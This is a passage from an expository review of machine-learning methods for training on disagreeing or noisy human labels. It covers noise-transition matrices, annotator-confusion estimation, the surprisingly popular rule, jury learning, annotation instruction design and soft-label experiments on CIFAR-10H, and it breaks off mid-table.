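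In their "forward" correction, the network predicts the true label, and the matrix converts that prediction into one about the observed label. If annotators are right 70% of the time and the network assigns probability q to 408 being the correct product, the predicted probability that an annotator answers 408 is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. Training applies cross-entropy to this converted probability. Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the probability matches the annotator distribution, here 0.7, which requires q = 1. After training, the developer drops the matrix and keeps the network.

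The "backward" correction instead multiplies the loss by the inverse of the matrix. With these error rates, the loss on an observed answer of 408 becomes 1.75 times the ordinary loss on 408 minus 0.75 times the ordinary loss on 398. For an observed answer of 398, the formula is the same with 408 and 398 swapped. When 70% of the answers are 408, the terms for 398 cancel on average, leaving the ordinary loss on 408. Patrini and colleagues usually got better results from the forward correction. They suspect that inverting the matrix causes numerical problems, or that the backward loss is harder to optimize.

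Both corrections need the matrix. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from "perfect examples", items that certainly belong to one class. If a photograph clearly shows a cat and a network trained on the noisy labels gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, then annotators presumably label cats as dogs 20% of the time. For each class, the researchers use the images that the network assigns to it with very high confidence as perfect examples. This method works only if such examples exist and the network has accurately learned the distribution of noisy labels.

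They tested the method by corrupting labels. In the hardest version, they changed 60% of the labels in certain classes to a similar class, such as bird to airplane, so most of the labels on birds were wrong. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels.

| Data set | No added noise | Noise, no correction | Noise, forward correction with estimated matrix | Noise, forward correction with known matrix |
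|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.9% | 53.0% | 64.9% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (32-layer network) | 90.1% | 53.6% | 77.6% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 68.5% | 17.1% | 15.9% | 68.4% |

The network recovered nearly all the lost accuracy with the true matrix, even though the most common label for many images was wrong. Patrini and colleagues call the matrix estimator the bottleneck. With an estimated matrix, the network recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse than with no correction.

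The gain was much smaller on real errors. Clothing1M contains a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels, and the researchers calculated its noise matrix from 50,000 images that also had curated labels. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. A network trained only on the 50,000 curated labels reached 75.2%. Further training on the curated labels brought the corrected network to 80.4%, a record at the time. The researchers didn't give the uncorrected network the same further training, so the correction's contribution to that result is unknown.

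One likely reason for the small gain is that real errors depend on the item as well as its class. Suppose annotators mark equations as right or wrong. Everybody marks 2 + 2 = 4 as right and 2 + 2 = 5 as wrong, but only 70% mark 17 × 24 = 408 as right. A single noise matrix has to cover all three equations, and the two easy ones force the estimated annotator accuracy close to 1. The network can then match the 70% on the hard one only by giving it a probability of about 0.7 of being correct, which is the vote share that the correction was supposed to replace.

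### Why the loss can't separate truth from error

Patrini and colleagues fix the noise matrix before the final round of training. If the network had to learn the matrix at the same time as the true label, cross-entropy couldn't determine either one, because it depends only on the predicted probability of each observed answer. Many combinations lead to the same 0.7 for 408:

| Assumed accuracy of annotators | Predicted probability that 408 is correct | Predicted share answering 408 | Expected loss |
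|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.7 | 0.611 |

Three explanations fit the votes equally well. There may be a certain answer that annotators sometimes get wrong, the annotators may be infallible and the answer itself only 70% certain, or 398 may be correct and most people get it wrong.

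Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, face this problem when estimating a separate confusion matrix for each annotator. To choose among the combinations, they add a penalty to the loss equal to a small constant times the sum of the matrices' traces. A matrix's trace is the sum of its diagonal entries, which here are the probabilities of correct answers. Training then favors the combination with the least accurate annotators who could still have produced the labels. Among the rows above with an accuracy over one half, that is the row with 0.7, where 408 is certainly correct.

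An accuracy of 0.3 would make the trace smaller still, so the method needs an assumption to exclude it. Tanno and colleagues assume that, on average over annotators, people give each answer more often when it is correct than when any other answer is, a condition they call diagonal dominance. They prove that the smallest trace then identifies the true matrices. Suppose the network sometimes mistakes one true class for another, while the combined predictions still match the labels. Each annotator's real probability of answering correctly is a weighted average of the estimated probabilities of giving that answer under the various true classes. An average can't exceed its largest term, and under the assumption the largest term is the estimated probability of a correct answer. So the estimates can't understate accuracy, and their trace equals the true value only when the network always identifies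 the true class correctly. For several annotators, the same argument applies to the average of their matrices.

Tanno and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with four simulated annotators, one of whom systematically gave categories the wrong names. On average, only 45% of the annotators' labels were correct. When all four labeled every image, an ordinary network trained on the majority vote reached 52.3% accuracy and the new method reached 81.2%. With one label per image, the figures were 36.0% and 77.7%. Most of the improvement came from modeling the annotators separately, and the penalty added only about one percentage point in each case. Tanno and colleagues attribute the good results without the penalty to an unexplained robustness of deep networks to noise.

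They also applied the method to heart ultrasound images that sonographers of varying experience had labeled by view. For the reference answers, they kept only images on which the three most experienced sonographers agreed. This is a sensible way to get a cleaner test, but it leaves out the images on which those three disagreed and still assumes that the label they agreed on is correct.

*When Annotators Disagree* (Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues) estimates the noise matrix from how often annotators agree, without needing perfect examples. Suppose two classes are equally common and two annotators are each right 70% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. An agreement rate of 0.58 implies an accuracy of either 0.7 or 0.3. The paper rules out 0.3 by assuming that every annotator is right more than half the time. It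 also assumes that all annotators have the same symmetric matrix, that their errors are independent given the true label, and that the class frequencies are known.

However, an agreement rate of 0.58 can also arise without any errors. If opinion on every comment divides 70/30, two random annotators will agree 58% of the time.

### When many people make the same mistake

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because they knew it as a large, historic city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg. Only about a third of a group of MIT students got it right, according to an interview with McCoy reported by the trade publication RetailWire. If 22 of 33 people said yes, the calculation that assumes independent errors and 70% accuracy would give odds of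 about 11,000 to one in favor of the wrong answer.

Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because people on both sides were about equally sure. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no rule based on votes and confidence alone can always find the correct answer, even with perfectly rational voters. In their example, two questions have the same votes and the same confidence levels but opposite correct answers. The questions differ in the background knowledge that everybody shares, which shapes each person's opinion and so is counted again with every vote.

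Their solution is to also ask each person to predict how other people will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule then selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. Voters know both figures but not which situation they are in, so their average prediction falls between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% vote yes. That is fewer than predicted, which means "no" got more votes than predicted, and the rule selects it. In the real data, people who voted yes expected almost everyone to agree with them, while people who voted no expected to be in the minority.

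A confusion matrix could also overturn this majority if somebody knew the two figures. Each "yes" would multiply the odds that Philadelphia is the capital by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each "no" would divide them by 0.4/0.1, or 4. Sixty "yes" votes and forty "no" votes would therefore be overwhelming evidence against Philadelphia. Dawid and Skene's method would need many similar questions to learn such figures, whereas the surprisingly popular rule gets the information it needs from the voters' predictions on a single question.

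Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capital questions but only 14% on general knowledge questions, partly because people mostly predicted nearly even splits on the latter, which left little room for an answer to be more popular than predicted. The theoretical guarantee assumes an unlimited number of ideally rational voters. It also covers only the best answer that the voters' evidence supports, so the rule can't identify Harrisburg as a state capital if no voter has heard of it.

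Prelec and colleagues also simulated many questions on which voters shared background knowledge to varying degrees. A 90% majority was correct about 90% of the time, and a 55% majority did little better than chance, even with large samples. These accuracies are much closer to the vote shares than to the near-certainty that independent errors would imply. So 0.967 may be a worse estimate than 0.7 when nobody knows how much the annotators' evidence overlaps, even for a question with a right answer.

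Few annotation projects collect predictions about other people's answers, but many record who the annotators are. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses this information to model groups whose members disagree with the majority in the same way. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens object that existing methods treat consensus as correct, which makes a minority group's considered judgments look like incompetence. Their model gives every item a separate true label for each group. It also estimates the probability that each annotator answers without regard to her group's label. Otherwise, she reports that label.

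Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other. Each of the 500 items had five labels. As the groups differed on more items, Dawid and Skene's method and four other methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG recovered fewer when annotators answered carelessly more often, because some items had very few minority labels.

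This model allows whole groups to differ, but it doesn't allow a whole group to be wrong. If the seven people who copied an answer to 17 × 24 belonged to one group, the model would record their answer as true for that group. The simulation can't test whether it is appropriate to assume a separate truth for each group, because the researchers gave each group its own true labels. For arithmetic, one would need a model with a single true answer and a source of error shared within each group.

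### Does the model find a truth or assume one?

Critics of the latent true label say that these methods assume the single truth they appear to discover. Dawid and Skene's formula returns a probability for each class, whatever the votes are about. With equal prevalences and annotators rated at 70% accuracy, seven votes for "rude" and three against give a probability of 0.967 that the comment is truly rude. If a hundred people split the same way, the probability would be almost 1, although thirty of them might have read the comment carefully and still disagree. Pullin and colleagues acknowledge this in a parenthesis, saying that the model estimates the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined".

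The penalty of Tanno and colleagues rests on the same assumption. They say that they assume one true answer per image and that this fails when images are truly ambiguous. Suppose every comment in a data set splits either 70/30 or 30/70. The smallest trace that satisfies their condition corresponds to annotators who are right 70% of the time, which gives every comment a definite verdict. The method would reach this result whether the minority had made mistakes or had different standards. The surprisingly popular rule doesn't distinguish these cases either. It would return "rude" or "not rude", whichever answer was more common than predicted.

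Defenders can reply by pointing to questions that have a single true answer, whether or not a model assumes one, and whose answer can be checked independently. Prelec and colleagues asked 25 dermatologists, with an average of 10.5 years of experience, to judge photographs of 80 skin lesions. All the lesions had been biopsied, so the researchers knew which were malignant without relying on anyone's opinion of the photographs. After correction for chance, the surprisingly popular rule agreed with the biopsies better than majority voting did. An atlas can also settle the question about Philadelphia.

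Much of medicine lacks a check as good as a biopsy. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites studies, including work on dermatology by Stutz and colleagues, showing that uncertain reference answers cause problems in evaluation. The paper argues that when the reference is a majority label with low certainty, an expert may score no better than someone answering at random. For example, if a panel splits evenly between two diagnoses and chance decides which becomes the reference, a doctor who always gives the right diagnosis will match it only half the time. If a disease is present or absent regardless of what the panel thinks, the low score is due to a fault in the reference, and a network trained to reproduce the panel's split would copy that fault.

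Verified cases can also provide information about labeling errors that votes alone can't. With biopsies on a few hundred lesions, a developer could measure how often each dermatologist is wrong on malignant and on benign ones, and whether several of them tend to miss the same lesions. The developer could then apply those error rates to photographs of lesions that nobody has biopsied, but only as far as those lesions resemble the verified ones. The error rates don't carry over to the rude comment, where a defender of the latent true label would first have to say what could verify the label as a biopsy does for a lesion.

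## The view that the target depends on who is asked and what they are asked

Both views so far treat the target as a fact about the item, either how people divide over it or which answer is correct. Other researchers object that a vote share describes particular people answering a particular question. If a developer recruits different people or words the question differently, a different prediction minimizes cross-entropy, even though the item is the same and nobody has changed their mind. On this view, an item has no single annotator distribution for a model to learn.

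### One comment, two pools

Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B would call a comment rude. If a fraction w of the annotator pool comes from A, the probability that a random annotator answers "rude" is

p = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.8w

Reducing A's share of the pool from 60% to 30% lowers the target from 0.58 to 0.34 and changes the majority label from "rude" to "not rude". A developer could get any target from 0.1 to 0.9 by choosing w. The 70/30 split on the rude comment could come from a pool with 75% of its members from A.

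Collecting votes from a thousand annotators in the 60% pool would give a more precise estimate of 0.58, but it wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 0.34. The mixture is also a poor forecast for a member of either group. A network that receives only the comment has to make the same prediction for every annotator, and the lowest expected loss it can reach on this pool is 0.680. If it were also given each annotator's group, it could predict 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the expected loss would fall to 0.325.

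The mix of annotators often depends on who happened to be recruited. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) found that the annotators behind each comment in a large data set on toxic language were, on average, 74% White. Annotators from different groups also answer differently. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and in which young adults and LGBTQ+ people were more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic.

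Even careful recruitment involves choosing a target. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected judgments of sexism in YouTube comments written in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. In a first pilot, they required only that annotators live in the right country, and some participants' answers differed markedly from the rest. They then required nationality, country of birth and country of residence all to match. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn how each dialect community judges sexism, but it also means the researchers decided whose answers would count before any training began.

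A defender of the annotator distribution can accept all of this. Weerasooriya and colleagues define ground truth relative to a population, and 0.58 is correct for that population once it is named. The remaining dispute is over the default, because when nobody has named a population, the network learns the opinions of whichever annotators took the job.

Believers in a latent true label have a different reply, which is that an item can have a right answer even though its vote share depends on who is in the pool. Suppose 95% of accountants and 45% of ten-year-olds work out 17 × 24 correctly. The answer 408 gets a vote share of 0.7 from a pool with equal numbers of each and 0.95 from a pool of accountants, but the product is 408 in both cases.

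### One output per annotator

If a data set records each annotator's group, a developer can change the mix without buying new labels. To make the pool that is 60% group A count like the one that is 30% group A, she multiplies the loss on every label from A by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and on every label from B by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. The prediction that minimizes the loss then moves from 0.58 to 0.34. But the network still learns only one mix, so a developer who wants another has to train it again.

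Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, keep each annotator's labels separate throughout training. A shared language model produces an embedding of each text, and each annotator has a small output layer on top. The loss for a text is the sum of the cross-entropies for the annotators who labeled it. The expected loss is therefore lowest when each output gives the probability that its annotator would choose each label. After training, the developer chooses how to combine the outputs, either by majority vote or with any set of weights.

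They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labeled the posts for hate speech, with about three labeling each post. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Against the majority label, the network with separate outputs scored 59.5 and an ordinary network trained on majority labels scored 57.3. The extra outputs added less than two minutes to a training run of about twenty minutes.

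This comparison is somewhat unfair to the new method. The input didn't identify the three people who had labeled a test post, so the network predicted the majority label among all 18. If those three were unrepresentative, a correct prediction about the 18 would count as a mistake.

The main drawback of separate outputs is that they need many labels from each annotator. The Gab annotators labeled about 4,800 posts each on average. In a second data set, which labels emotions in Reddit posts, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels and six had fewer than 100. On this data set, the separate outputs did worse than majority-label training on four of six emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the separate outputs did better on four of six, although the ranges of scores overlapped in both comparisons. Large crowdsourced data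 sets can have thousands of annotators who each label very little, and many include only majority labels or percentages, which can't be used to train a network with separate outputs.

### Juries

Gordon and colleagues designed a method for data of that kind. Their data set has 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five annotators. Most of the 17,280 annotators rated just 20 comments. The researchers borrowed a technique from film recommendation, where a service predicts a viewer's taste partly from the tastes of similar viewers. Their model combines representations of the comment, the individual annotator and the annotator's group memberships, such as gender, race and political affiliation.

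After training, the developer chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws matching annotators from the data set, predicts each one's rating and averages the twelve. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median result. The training target is one person's rating, and the mix of people enters the calculation only when the developer chooses the jury. Gordon and colleagues trained with squared error on a scale from 0 to 4, not with cross-entropy, so their model predicts an average rating instead of a probability for each label. The same design would work with cross-entropy.

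In the example with two groups, a jury with seven members from A and five from B has an expected "rude" share of 0.57. With five from A and seven from B, the share is 0.43, so changing two seats reverses the verdict. The jury program can find the smallest change in composition that would reverse a decision.

Gordon and colleagues tested the jury model on new comments rated by annotators from the training data. An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, was off by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury model given only each annotator's groups was off by 0.81, and the full model, which was also given the annotator's identity, was off by 0.61. Group membership alone therefore gave less than a third of the improvement. The full model's error also differed less between groups. It was 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators, compared with 1.12 and 0.83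 for the ordinary classifier.

Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. The 16 juries they analyzed had 2.9 times the data set's share of non-White members and, on average, reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The researchers attribute the reversals to the juries' more diverse composition. But they didn't compare these juries with juries of the original composition under the same model, so some of the reversals may come from the model being better.

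This approach needs few labels per person but many personal details. Gordon and colleagues warn that a leak could expose private facts such as an annotator's sexual orientation. Narrow groups also contain few annotators. The test set had ratings from more than 11,000 annotators, but only 54 were conservative Hispanic men.

Clustering avoids some of these drawbacks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree with one another and trains a model for each cluster, as Davani and colleagues had suggested for large pools. It reports better results than both majority-label training and a model per annotator, with less computation. The method doesn't require a demographic survey, but without one a developer can't say whose views each cluster represents.

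Bazaid and Zubiaga's results are less encouraging. They had 6,731 comments, and the same three people labeled every comment in a given dialect, so each output had roughly 1,500 training labels even when they trained on only one dialect. The table shows the average results of two Arabic language models trained on all three dialects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "sexist" and "not sexist", on a scale from 0 to 1.

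| Training | Macro-F1 against majority label | Average gap between predicted and actual share of "sexist" votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.765 | 0.25 |
| Vote shares | 0.774 | 0.23 |
| One output per annotator | 0.774 | 0.22 |

Modeling individual annotators was hardly better than training on vote shares, and neither method reliably identified the comments that would divide the annotators. This is compatible with the large gains Gordon and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. Knowing who the annotator is helps predict that person's answer. It helps much less in predicting the average of three people's answers when the same three answered every time, because a network trained on their vote shares has already learned their mix of opinions.

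### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

Changing the question can change the target as much as changing the annotators. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of annotation instructions. Under descriptive instructions, annotators give their own judgment, as they would in a survey. Under prescriptive instructions, they apply a given rule, whether or not they agree with it.

To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to judge whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

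| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Prescriptive, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

If every post split its annotators in the same proportion, 73.9% agreement would correspond to a split of about 85/15, and 93.7% to about 97/3. Annotators were randomly assigned to groups, so the difference comes from the instructions. The detail in the guidelines evidently mattered more than the official wording of the question, since the control group agreed with one another no more than people who were giving their own opinions.

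This distinction settles part of the disagreement between the other two views. Under descriptive instructions, a dissenting vote is data about what someone believes, and averaging it away defeats the purpose of asking. Under detailed prescriptive instructions, the rule usually implies a correct answer. A dissenting vote then means that the annotator misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, so a method like Dawid and Skene's, which treats votes as error-prone reports, makes sense even for hate speech. A social media company that must enforce its own policy would want such labels. Röttger and colleagues criticize data sets whose creators never chose between the two kinds of instructions, because the labels then neither survey opinion properly nor apply a rule consistently.

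Both kinds of instruction have practical limits. A survey needs dozens or hundreds of annotators per item to represent a population. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite recruited 641 people but covered only 15 texts. Guidelines always leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment.

### Judging facts and judging violations

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people find a rule violation exactly when they see the feature the rule forbids, such as a large dog. It used four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

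For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 images or short texts and collected 20 labels per item in each of two conditions. In the descriptive condition, annotators said whether each feature was present without ever seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if an annotator reported any of the three features. In the normative condition, annotators read the rule, said whether the item violated it and then picked the features that justified their answer.

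The share of annotators whose answers implied a violation was usually higher in the descriptive condition than in the normative one. The two conditions differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and pets. For 37.8% of the meals, the labels differed significantly between conditions, as they did for 63% of the meals that people disagreed about most. The researchers also told some annotators what the feature labels were for, such as judging whether clothes suited an office or school, but their answers still differed significantly from the normative ones.

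Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" accuses somebody of breaking a rule. A person who is 60% sure that a dog is large might well call it large but decline to call it a violation. Some of the gap may also come from combining three answers. If an annotator wrongly reports each of three absent features 5% of the time, the researchers' procedure finds a violation 14% of the time. Annotators also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often in the descriptive condition, which is evidence against this second explanation. But that comparison is imperfect too, because people who had just answered "no violation" had little reason to pick any features.

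The difference carries over to trained networks. Models trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate at predicting normative judgments than models trained on normative labels, and they predicted too many violations. The loss of accuracy was similar to that from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the data. As in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, models did better when their training labels were of the same kind as the test labels. Here, however, the intended use justifies the choice of test labels. If a landlord wants software to decide violations as people would, it should be scored against labels from people who were asked to decide violations.

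Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger's question types as descriptive, because deciding whether a post is hateful, even by detailed criteria, differs from deciding whether it breaks a platform's rules. The same pool of people could therefore give the rude comment at least three targets: how many find it rude, how many think it fits a written definition of rudeness, and how many would rule that it violates a policy against rudeness.

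### Answers that people would also have accepted

The target also depends on the answer format. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which more than one answer can be reasonable. Annotators usually have to choose a single option (a forced choice), but researchers can instead let them mark every option they find reasonable (a response set), much as Aroyo and Welty let their workers tick several relations.

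Seventy votes in a hundred for "rude" can come from very different opinions:

| Accept only "rude" | Accept only "not rude" | Accept both | Of those who accept both, share choosing "rude" | Votes for "rude" | Accept "rude" | Accept "not rude" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | – | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 50% | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

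In the top row, 30% of people would object if a moderator called the comment rude, and in the other two rows nobody would, but cross-entropy on the forced choices gives 0.7 in all three cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if nobody answers by mistake, forced choices determine the proportions of the response sets only when the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible set has its own option. Here, that would require a third option for "either answer is reasonable" and an instruction to use it whenever it applies.

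Another solution is to collect the response sets and give the network a separate yes-or-no output for each answer. Cross-entropy on each output is then lowest when the output equals the fraction of people who accept that answer, and these fractions needn't add up to one. For 17 × 24 this would change little, because hardly anyone who answers 408 would also accept 398.

Guerdan and colleagues show how much the hidden information can matter in a case study of "judges", language models that rate texts in place of people. They used human toxicity ratings of online comments, with "not toxic" and "hard to say" combined into one category. Nobody knows how many people in that category would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several values. For each value, they used the same human votes to measure how often a judge's decision to allow or suppress a comment matched the decision implied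 by the human ratings. If none of those people would have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% would have, the figures were 42% and 100%. This would be expected if Mistral Small called nearly every comment toxic, because that decision matches the human ratings once enough raters would have accepted the label.

### Who chooses the weights

Critics reply that splitting the pool into groups leaves disagreement within each group. In the worked example, one in ten members of A disagrees with the rest, so the group's target of 0.9 still mixes different views, and splitting A by age or religion could give different targets. Bazaid and Zubiaga's study supports this criticism. Its three Moroccan annotators matched on nationality, birthplace, residence and dialect, yet one called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%. Carelessness is an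 unlikely explanation, because all nine annotators in the study did well on hidden test items with clear answers.

Defining a separate target for each person doesn't settle the target completely, because people aren't fully consistent. When Bazaid and Zubiaga showed annotators a comment a second time, the annotators repeated their earlier label 93% of the time on average. A platform also has to either keep a comment or remove it, so somebody must decide how much each person's opinion counts. Jury learning gives that decision to the developer, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who seats racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They also warn that platforms might use juries to avoid taking responsibility for their policies.

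Defenders answer that the weights exist whether or not anyone sets them deliberately. A developer who trains on whatever labels are available has also chosen a jury, perhaps without knowing it. In the data that Gordon and colleagues used, that jury was 74% White. If the developer has to choose the jury explicitly, other people can examine the choice and object to it. Gordon and colleagues propose that organizations publish their jury compositions and let outsiders try alternatives, and they compare the resulting disputes to legal challenges over the removal of jurors. Röttger and colleagues make a similar point about written guidelines, which people can read and contest.

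This answers the complaint that conditioning on groups introduces an arbitrary choice, since the choice was already there, but it doesn't show how to choose well. Two platforms could publish juries that are 60% and 30% group A, defend them as representing their own users, and still give the same comment opposite labels. That may be acceptable for a rule about what each community tolerates, but the jurors' expertise would matter more than how well they represent the users if the task were a diagnosis or a multiplication.

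## Do trained networks recover the annotator distribution?

Once a developer has chosen the pool of annotators and what to ask them, the annotator distribution is well defined, and it minimizes expected cross-entropy. A network can still miss this distribution because it learns from only a sample of the pool's votes, and a large network can lower its loss on that sample in ways that make its predictions worse. Several experiments measure how close trained networks get to the annotator distribution and what goes wrong when they miss it.

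### How much a few votes reveal

The standard error of a vote share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of the annotator pool that would give that label and n is the number of votes. If 70% of the pool would call a comment rude, the standard error is 0.20 with five votes and 0.05 with a hundred. Five annotators drawn at random from this pool would all agree about 17% of the time, so agreement among five annotators is weak evidence that the whole pool agrees.

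Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022), in *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*, examined this problem on 6,393 image-label pairs, such as a photograph and the word "muffin". Five annotators answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" for each pair, and all five answered "yes" for 2,487 of them. The researchers then simulated new panels by drawing answers at random, based on the recorded votes. They expected 2,692 unanimous "yes" panels when they took the vote shares at face value, but only 1,868 when they allowed some probability for answers that nobody had given. Five votes per pair are too few to tell which figure is closer, because they provide very little information about how common an unseen answer is.

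Sampling error also affects tests of a model. Even if a model predicts the rude comment's true share of 0.7 exactly, its KL divergence from the shares of five random votes averages 0.12. With a hundred votes, the average falls to about 0.005. Most of the useful tests therefore use CIFAR-10H, which has 51 votes per image, or ChaosNLI, which has a hundred per item.

### Soft labels and fresh hard labels

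The derivation predicts that a network will learn the same distribution from soft labels as from single labels drawn at random from the same votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this on CIFAR-10H. They trained an 18-layer image network from scratch on 8,000 of the images for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and tested it on the other 2,000, repeating the experiment with ten random seeds. In one version, each image kept its full vote shares as a soft label. In another, each image got a new hard label, drawn from those shares, at the start of every epoch. A third version used majority labels.

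| Training labels | Cross-entropy against held-out vote shares | KL from the vote shares | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 0.356 | 86.9% |
| New hard label every epoch | 0.505 | 0.352 | 87.0% |
| Majority labels | 0.728 | 0.575 | 85.7% |

The small difference between soft and freshly drawn labels isn't statistically significant, and both did much better than majority labels. Each image needs its own votes, though. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh swapped vote shares among the images, the loss rose to 2.297, close to the 2.303 that a network would score by giving every class a probability of one tenth.

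These results confirm the prediction about which kinds of label are equivalent, but the networks didn't recover the annotator distribution. Subtracting the KL from the cross-entropy gives the entropy of the held-out votes, 0.154, which is the lowest loss any prediction could achieve. About 70% of the soft-label network's loss is above this minimum. Sampling error in the votes explains little of that excess, because with 51 votes on an image that divides people between two classes, a perfect prediction would have an average KL of only about 0.01.

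Much of the advantage of soft labels over majority labels also seems to come from a general reduction in confidence. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested two standard techniques that weren't designed to use minority votes. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed part of each hard label's probability to the other classes, reduced the loss to 0.626. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, reduced it to 0.553, four fifths of the way from the majority-label loss to the soft-label loss. But neither technique helped the network learn which images people disagree about. The correlation between prediction entropy and vote entropy was 0.21 with label smoothing, 0.25 with mixup, 0.29 with majority labels and 0.39 with soft labels.

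### The noise that sampling adds

In theory, sampled labels add the most noise to the gradient on the items that people disagree about most. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh confirmed this in the network's last layer, where the gradient's variance had a correlation of 0.94 with the entropy of the votes.

The noise did not visibly harm the final predictions, but networks trained on sampled labels reached flatter solutions, where the loss curves less sharply as the weights change. Their maximum curvature was 105, compared with 242 for soft labels. A method called multipass, which shuffles each image's votes once and then goes through them in that order, one per epoch, produced equally flat solutions, so random drawing alone doesn't explain the difference. Both methods give the network hard labels that change from epoch to epoch.

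The researchers also simulated smaller panels by drawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes for each image from its recorded vote shares. The table shows the loss measured against the full vote shares.

| Training method | 5 votes | 10 votes | 25 votes | 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| New hard label every epoch | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.529 |
| Multipass | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.524 |

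Both hard-label methods did better than soft labels at every panel size, as did a second run of multipass with the votes in another order. The expected-loss argument doesn't predict this, because all the methods use the same simulated votes. This may be because five votes often give the wrong shares, and a network can fit a wrong soft label more closely than labels that keep changing. The hard-label advantage was larger on images whose simulated votes were further from the full ones, which fits this explanation, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.05 to 0.16.

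The evidence for any advantage is weak. This experiment had only five random seeds, and if one method beats another in all five, the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. The researchers' correction for 12 comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0042, so five seeds were too few for any result to pass, and at least eight were needed. The losses also vary in ways that the number of votes doesn't explain. All the methods did worse with 50 votes than with 25, and soft labels made from 50 simulated votes gave a loss of 0.563, compared with 0.510 for the full shares in the main experiment. That unexplained gap is larger than any advantage in the table.

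### Memorizing single labels

Most data sets have one fixed label per item. Suppose 70% of annotators would label each of ten thousand comments "rude", but each comment has a label from only one annotator. The best prediction for every comment is a 0.7 probability of "rude". But a network large enough to memorize the labels can give each recorded label a probability of 0.99, which reduces its training loss to 0.01.

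A second annotator labels the same comments, and her answers match the recorded ones 58% of the time. The memorizing network's average loss on her answers is therefore 0.58 × 0.010 + 0.42 × 4.605, or 1.94, while guessing 50/50 on every comment would give a loss of 0.693. The network has become far too confident, even though cross-entropy is strictly proper and every label came from a randomly drawn member of the pool.

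Gheibi and Ghazizadeh produced a milder form of this by changing how often they replaced the sampled labels:

| Epochs before a new label | Loss against held-out vote shares |
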